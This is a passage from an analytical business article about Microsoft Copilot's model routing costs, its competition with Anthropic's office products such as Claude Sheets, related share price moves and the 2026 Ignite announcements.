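Now suppose a new version of B scores 90. A is still better, but B passes the minimum of 88 and costs less, so all 400 budgets move to B. They now cost $60, and the day's total falls to $78. A's maker loses all its income from Copilot because B improved by six points.

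Real work would move more gradually, because "building a budget" includes both easy and hard cases and each model has its own strengths. In the summer, Copilot Cowork's automatic setting still divided work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

The example also shows why the October account is hard to judge from outside. If Microsoft had lowered the minimum for budgets from 88 to 80, the old version of B would have qualified and the same work would have moved. Where customers pay a flat fee, Microsoft has a reason to set the minimum low because it keeps whatever it saves, but customers who get bad spreadsheets may cancel. Neither summary of the article reports a test of whether quality held up. 爱范儿 reports that the gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct costs of providing the service, improved noticeably.

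A router has to estimate how hard a request is before a model answers it, which is more difficult than the table suggests. "Update the forecast" could mean changing one cell or rebuilding a workbook with ten linked sheets. If the router mistakes a hard request for an easy one, the user gets a weak answer, while the opposite mistake only wastes money.

Jared Spataro (2026) wrote in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Microsoft's post for its November conference, that Auto chooses the amount of effort as well as the model, "balancing quality, speed, and cost". The router could therefore give the forecast to B with a long time to reason or to A with a short time, and using the cheaper model might not cost less overall.

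Besides saving money, a router gives some protection when a model becomes unavailable. According to its *Release notes* (2026), Anthropic suspended access to its new Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models on 12 June and began restoring it on 1 July. An agent built on one of those models would have been unusable for almost three weeks unless it could already switch to another. This was part of Lamanna's case against "model monogamy" in 2025, although he was thinking more of the effort of switching than of a sudden withdrawal.

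### Why the licensed model still costs money

People at Microsoft and journalists following them often call OpenAI's models "free". In the invented example, moving the budgets from A to B saves Microsoft $160 in fees but adds $60 in computing costs, for a gain of $100.

The computing can cost more than that when chips are scarce. Suppose Microsoft has no spare chips, and an Azure customer would pay 45 cents for the chip time that one budget takes on model B. Running the budget on B then costs Microsoft 45 cents in lost revenue. Microsoft would do better to rent out those chips and pay the outside supplier 40 cents for A, which runs on somebody else's machines. When Microsoft has idle chips, B is cheaper again.

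Azure was short of capacity for at least part of 2026, so Microsoft's real cost of using OpenAI's models in Copilot was probably closer to what other customers would have paid for the chips than to the price of electricity. Microsoft does not publish that figure, but Lamanna's decision suggests that OpenAI's models were still cheaper than Claude for much of the work.

Anthropic can win back work with lower prices as well as better models. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Anthropic said the model cost 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. The same cut would reduce model A's fee to 24 cents. If the chip time for a budget would rent for 30 cents, the router should now send the budgets back to A. In October Anthropic also released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for the kind of frequent, cost-sensitive tasks that Microsoft had begun moving to its own models in July.

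### Two billion dollars, and what it bought

Payments for Claude need not fall when its share of the work does. If Claude did 50 percent of 100 tasks one year and 30 percent of 200 tasks the next, its total would rise from 50 tasks to 60. Copilot grew about as fast in 2026, with its corporate users more than doubling since January to over 30 million.

Spread over 30 million users, $2 billion a year in Claude fees is about $5.60 per user per month, nearly a fifth of Copilot's $30 list price. A user who asks for a few summaries costs Microsoft almost nothing in Claude fees, but one who builds financial models with Opus all day could easily cost more than $30 a month. Microsoft may recover part of the $2 billion through its separate charges for Copilot Cowork. It is unclear whether the $2 billion includes Claude's use in GitHub Copilot.

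The sum is a rough answer to Judson Althoff's 2025 objection to Claude's price. At list prices, 15 million additional users bring in $5.4 billion a year, well over twice what Microsoft pays Anthropic. But large customers get discounts, and nobody outside Microsoft can say how many of those users came because of Claude. Some may have come because OpenAI's models improved during the year, because agent mode became the default, or because from May Microsoft sold Copilot in its $99 bundle to companies that might not have bought it alone. Leaving aside Copilot's other costs, Claude would have been a good purchase if it accounted for somewhat more than a third of the growth.

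Two customers in the October article had different experiences with Copilot. AT&T had expanded to about 18,000 seats and used it for the "lion's share" of its personal productivity automation. Nimesh Mehta, the chief information officer of the insurer National Life Group, said that employees who tried Copilot in 2023 had found it useless. When the company tested it again in spring 2026, it was clearly better, but the first impression had been so bad that most staff stayed with ChatGPT, and Mehta did not switch them back.

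Copilot's 30 million seats were still only about 7 percent of Microsoft 365's 450 million business seats. Lamanna planned to reach the rest through low prices. He told staff that Microsoft should be "the Costco of AI", after the discount warehouse chain, and not "some boutique" for the best-paid programmers. He needed cheap models to keep prices low, so the router mattered to his sales plan as well as to his costs. By October he was in a position to carry out the plan, because his organisation had grown to about 25,000 people, more than three times its size a year earlier, and included Office, Teams and Copilot's engineering.

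### Everyone builds the same application

On 25 September Microsoft introduced a new Copilot app. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app*, described it as a challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI and an attempt to get more people to use Copilot. The app had four main parts: Home, which combined ordinary chat with Copilot Cowork; Code, for writing software; Autopilot, an agent that stays on and works without waiting for a request; and full versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

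In 2023 Copilot was an assistant in a panel beside the document. The new app reversed this by putting Office inside Copilot. The user starts with a request, and the spreadsheet opens inside the assistant when there is something to edit.

Microsoft had taken the idea for Autopilot from OpenClaw, an open-source agent formerly called Clawdbot, which Nadella had tried in January. According to Parekh, Omar Shahine, who led the work on Autopilot, talked with Lamanna every day about rivals' agents, including Meta's. Microsoft's staff did not usually use outside tools this way, but Shahine called it a necessity.

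Anthropic and OpenAI were building much the same thing.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Anthropic | Claude Cowork's abilities in any conversation, with Claude Docs and Claude Slides |
| 25 September | Microsoft | The new Copilot app, announced |
| Late September | OpenAI | ChatGPT Space, a shared workspace |
| 16 October | OpenAI | ChatGPT Slides, for presentations |
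| 21 October | Anthropic | Claude Duet, an agent that acts without being asked, in preview |
| 10 November | Anthropic | Claude Sheets and Claude Whiteboards, in beta, and Claude Data |
| 12 November | Anthropic | Claude Meetings, in beta |
| 17 November | Microsoft | Home and Office in Copilot, generally available |

Anthropic merged its chat and agent nine days before Microsoft announced it would do the same. Users of both companies' earlier versions had to decide in advance whether a request was a question or a job, which is often hard to know.

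Anthropic had also removed some of the differences that Spataro relied on to sell Copilot Cowork in March. Since July, Claude Cowork had been able to run on remote servers, so a task continued after the user closed the laptop. That month Anthropic also extended its connection to Microsoft 365, which until then could only search and read. With an administrator's permission, Claude could now send email, change calendar entries, and create or update files in OneDrive and SharePoint, though it could still only read Teams. A company could therefore give the work for the account manager's meeting in the earlier example to Anthropic's agent and get most of the results in Microsoft's own applications.

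### Claude Sheets and Microsoft's share price

Anthropic made its most direct challenge to Office on 10 November, when it introduced a spreadsheet that Claude can build from a short request, such as one for a hiring budget, with tabs, formulas and drop-down lists (*Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data*, 2026). Claude can then edit individual cells, and it outlines each new edit. This addresses part of the problem Microsoft's researchers had found in repeated editing, because users can see which cells to check.

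Whiteboards is a shared canvas for planning. Claude can turn a spoken, disorganised plan into a timeline with owners and dates. Claude Data, which Anthropic had released in beta as Claude Dashboards in October, draws charts from a company's databases. A data team can certify the query that defines a measure such as monthly sales, so that two departments do not report different numbers for it. All three came with every paid Claude plan.

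Claude Sheets was not a replacement for Excel. Anthropic described its functions as simple for now and directed anyone who needed more to Excel, either by exporting the file or by using Claude's add-in there. Nicholas Lin, who leads the product, called the experience fairly basic and did not recommend it for financial modelling, according to *微软股价跳水，Anthropic上市前夕推出AI办公套件* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. He thought Microsoft's and Google's products were still useful, particularly for complex work in large companies.

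Investors were probably worried that files would stay in Claude. According to International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026), before Sheets, teams often moved Claude's first draft into another application, where Claude could not see their later changes. With Sheets, colleagues can keep working on the draft in Claude. A hiring budget that stays there for six months does not become part of the Microsoft 365 data that makes Copilot useful and customers reluctant to leave.

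Anthropic also let other companies, such as Adobe, place their applications inside Claude, and counted more than 9,000 connectors and plug-ins in its marketplace. Microsoft had told customers on its sales page that Claude had few ready-made connectors. That claim is hard to defend, even though the total includes plug-ins and many entries will be of no use to a given company.

Microsoft's shares fell quickly after the announcement, dropping as much as 3.5 percent during the day, according to the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報's *AI丨Anthropic推出辦公室工具 微軟股價即挫*, and closing 2.2 percent lower. About an hour after trading opened in New York the next morning, they were down another 2.2 percent, 每日經濟新聞's *微软股价在上一交易日收跌2.2%后再跌2.2%* (2026) reported.

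The link to Anthropic is more convincing here than for most of Microsoft's fall earlier in the year, because the shares dropped the same day, right after the news. The Chinese newspaper reported that American cloud and memory companies were rising at the same hour on the second day, with the data-centre operator CoreWeave up 20 percent, so a general fall in technology shares does not explain that day's drop. The 2.2 percent fall is small beside the 10 percent that Microsoft lost on 29 January over its own results, but it is a large reaction to a product whose own manager called it basic. Investors were presumably judging where Anthropic was heading.

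Microsoft also stood to gain from Anthropic's success. Anthropic planned to start trading on the stock market on 19 November at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, according to another headline in 每日经济新闻. That is four times the $350 billion valuation at which Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion a year earlier. If Microsoft paid in the full amount then, its shares could be worth at most about $20 billion, and somewhat less after dilution by later investors' new shares. That gain is far too small to offset the loss of Office customers. At Microsoft's share price in early March, a fall of 2.2 percent took about $67 billion off the company's value.

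Anthropic's listing also mattered to Azure. According to a headline in International Business Times, Anthropic planned to raise up to $62.5 billion. That was about twice the $30 billion it had promised to spend on Microsoft's cloud. The money would make Anthropic more likely to keep that promise over the next few years, although it would come from investors, not customers.

### What Microsoft's internal data measured

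In the week after Claude Sheets appeared, The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* reported that Microsoft's internal data suggested a smaller threat than the share price did, "at least so far". The data covered the use of Anthropic's features for using Claude inside Office applications, for example to sort email. *Microsoft-Daten* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German report on the same figures, names Word, Excel and Outlook.

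An office worker can use Claude in at least three ways, and the data concern only one of them.

| Where the employee uses Claude | Whom the employer pays | What Microsoft earns |
|---|---|---|
| In Microsoft's Copilot | Microsoft, which pays Anthropic | The Copilot fee, and credits for Copilot Cowork |
| In Anthropic's features inside Office | Usually Anthropic | The Office subscription, but perhaps no Copilot fee |
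| In Claude's own documents, slides and sheets | Anthropic | Possibly nothing |

Microsoft measured the use shown in the middle row. Weak use there is good news for Copilot, because an add-in in Excel competes directly with the Copilot button beside it. It is weak evidence about Claude Sheets, which had existed for only a few days and which people use outside Office. If employees stopped using Claude in Excel because they had begun making spreadsheets in Claude, Microsoft's data would show the same stall. The figures also cannot show low demand for Claude's models, since Copilot partly runs on them.

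The "stalling" headline is about growth, while Seyfferth's, that Claude does not come near Copilot in Office, is about the level of use. Low use would be unsurprising, because Microsoft sells Copilot to companies that already buy Office from it, and administrators have to let an outside company's software in. A stall would tell us more, because Anthropic had been improving its add-ins all year. Since March they had shared one conversation between Excel and PowerPoint, so that a change in the workbook could inform the slides. We can't tell how marked the stall was without the numbers and the period they cover.

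Microsoft also benefited from the story, which appeared just before the company's main autumn conference for business customers and a few days after its shares fell. The timing does not make the data wrong, but a finding in Anthropic's favour would have been less likely to become public.

Microsoft can still earn money in the middle row. Since March, companies that get Claude through Microsoft Foundry have been able to use it in Anthropic's Excel and PowerPoint add-ins. When they do, Microsoft keeps part of what they pay for the model.

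### Ignite

Before Microsoft's Ignite conference opened on 17 November, The Information's *Microsoft to Debut Products Aimed at Reducing Customers’ AI Costs* reported that the company would use the event to fend off Anthropic and other competitors, with new Copilot features and an Azure system to reduce what customers spend on running AI. Azure's customers had the same cost problem that Lamanna's router dealt with inside Copilot. If they build an agent on an expensive model and it becomes popular, their bill grows with every user.

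Home and Office in Copilot became generally available at the conference. Code was to follow within weeks, and customers in the Frontier early-access program began to get Autopilot. Spataro also announced plug-ins for sales, customer service, finance and law. Anthropic's plug-ins for some of the same fields had upset software investors in early February. An expanded Agent 365 was to help companies track their AI spending.

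In the new Home, the router can affect the customer's bill as well as Microsoft's costs. When a request in chat looks complex, Auto may suggest moving it to Copilot Cowork. Chat is included in the monthly fee, while Microsoft charges for Copilot Cowork by the task. For a long job the suggestion is probably sensible, because chat would do it badly. But Microsoft sets the threshold for the suggestion and earns money when an employee accepts it, so administrators have good reason to set spending limits in advance and watch how often the suggestion appears.

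Spataro said Microsoft 365 held more than 19.5 exabytes of data, up from more than 17 in April. Customers add 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files every week. He argued that a model needs more than access to this data, and that Work IQ's advantage is that it finds the relevant parts and ignores the rest. That is a fair description of the task, and the argument became more important once Anthropic's agent could read and write the same files. But Spataro did not compare how well each agent finds the right files.

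At the launch, Nadella apologised for an outage and said, "I know we have work to do" (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*). Reliability matters more when chat, agents and the Office applications share one app, because a single fault can stop all of them.

### Grok, and the change due on 9 December

Spataro wrote on 17 November that employees could manually select models "from OpenAI or Anthropic", and the models that Microsoft added to Copilot Cowork at Ignite came from those two companies. A few days before the conference, *Grok Bot versus Claude* (2026), a post on buckleyPLANET, a blog about Microsoft's workplace software, had reported that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had joined Claude in Copilot's model menu. Some customers may have seen Grok in a preview or as a separate agent, but Microsoft did not advertise it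 as a standard choice.

Claude, by contrast, was about to reach more people through the new default setting for Copilot customers in Europe, due on 9 December. The change does not affect Anthropic's own add-ins or Claude Sheets, although a German article about the internal data also mentioned it.

Microsoft's router lets it switch Claude on across Europe while moving work away from Claude to save money. The router can send a European customer's hardest spreadsheet to Anthropic and everything else to a cheaper model. If Claude were unavailable, that customer would get the cheaper model even when it wasn't good enough. Microsoft's payments to Anthropic will probably rise as a result, by an amount that depends on how often the router selects Claude.
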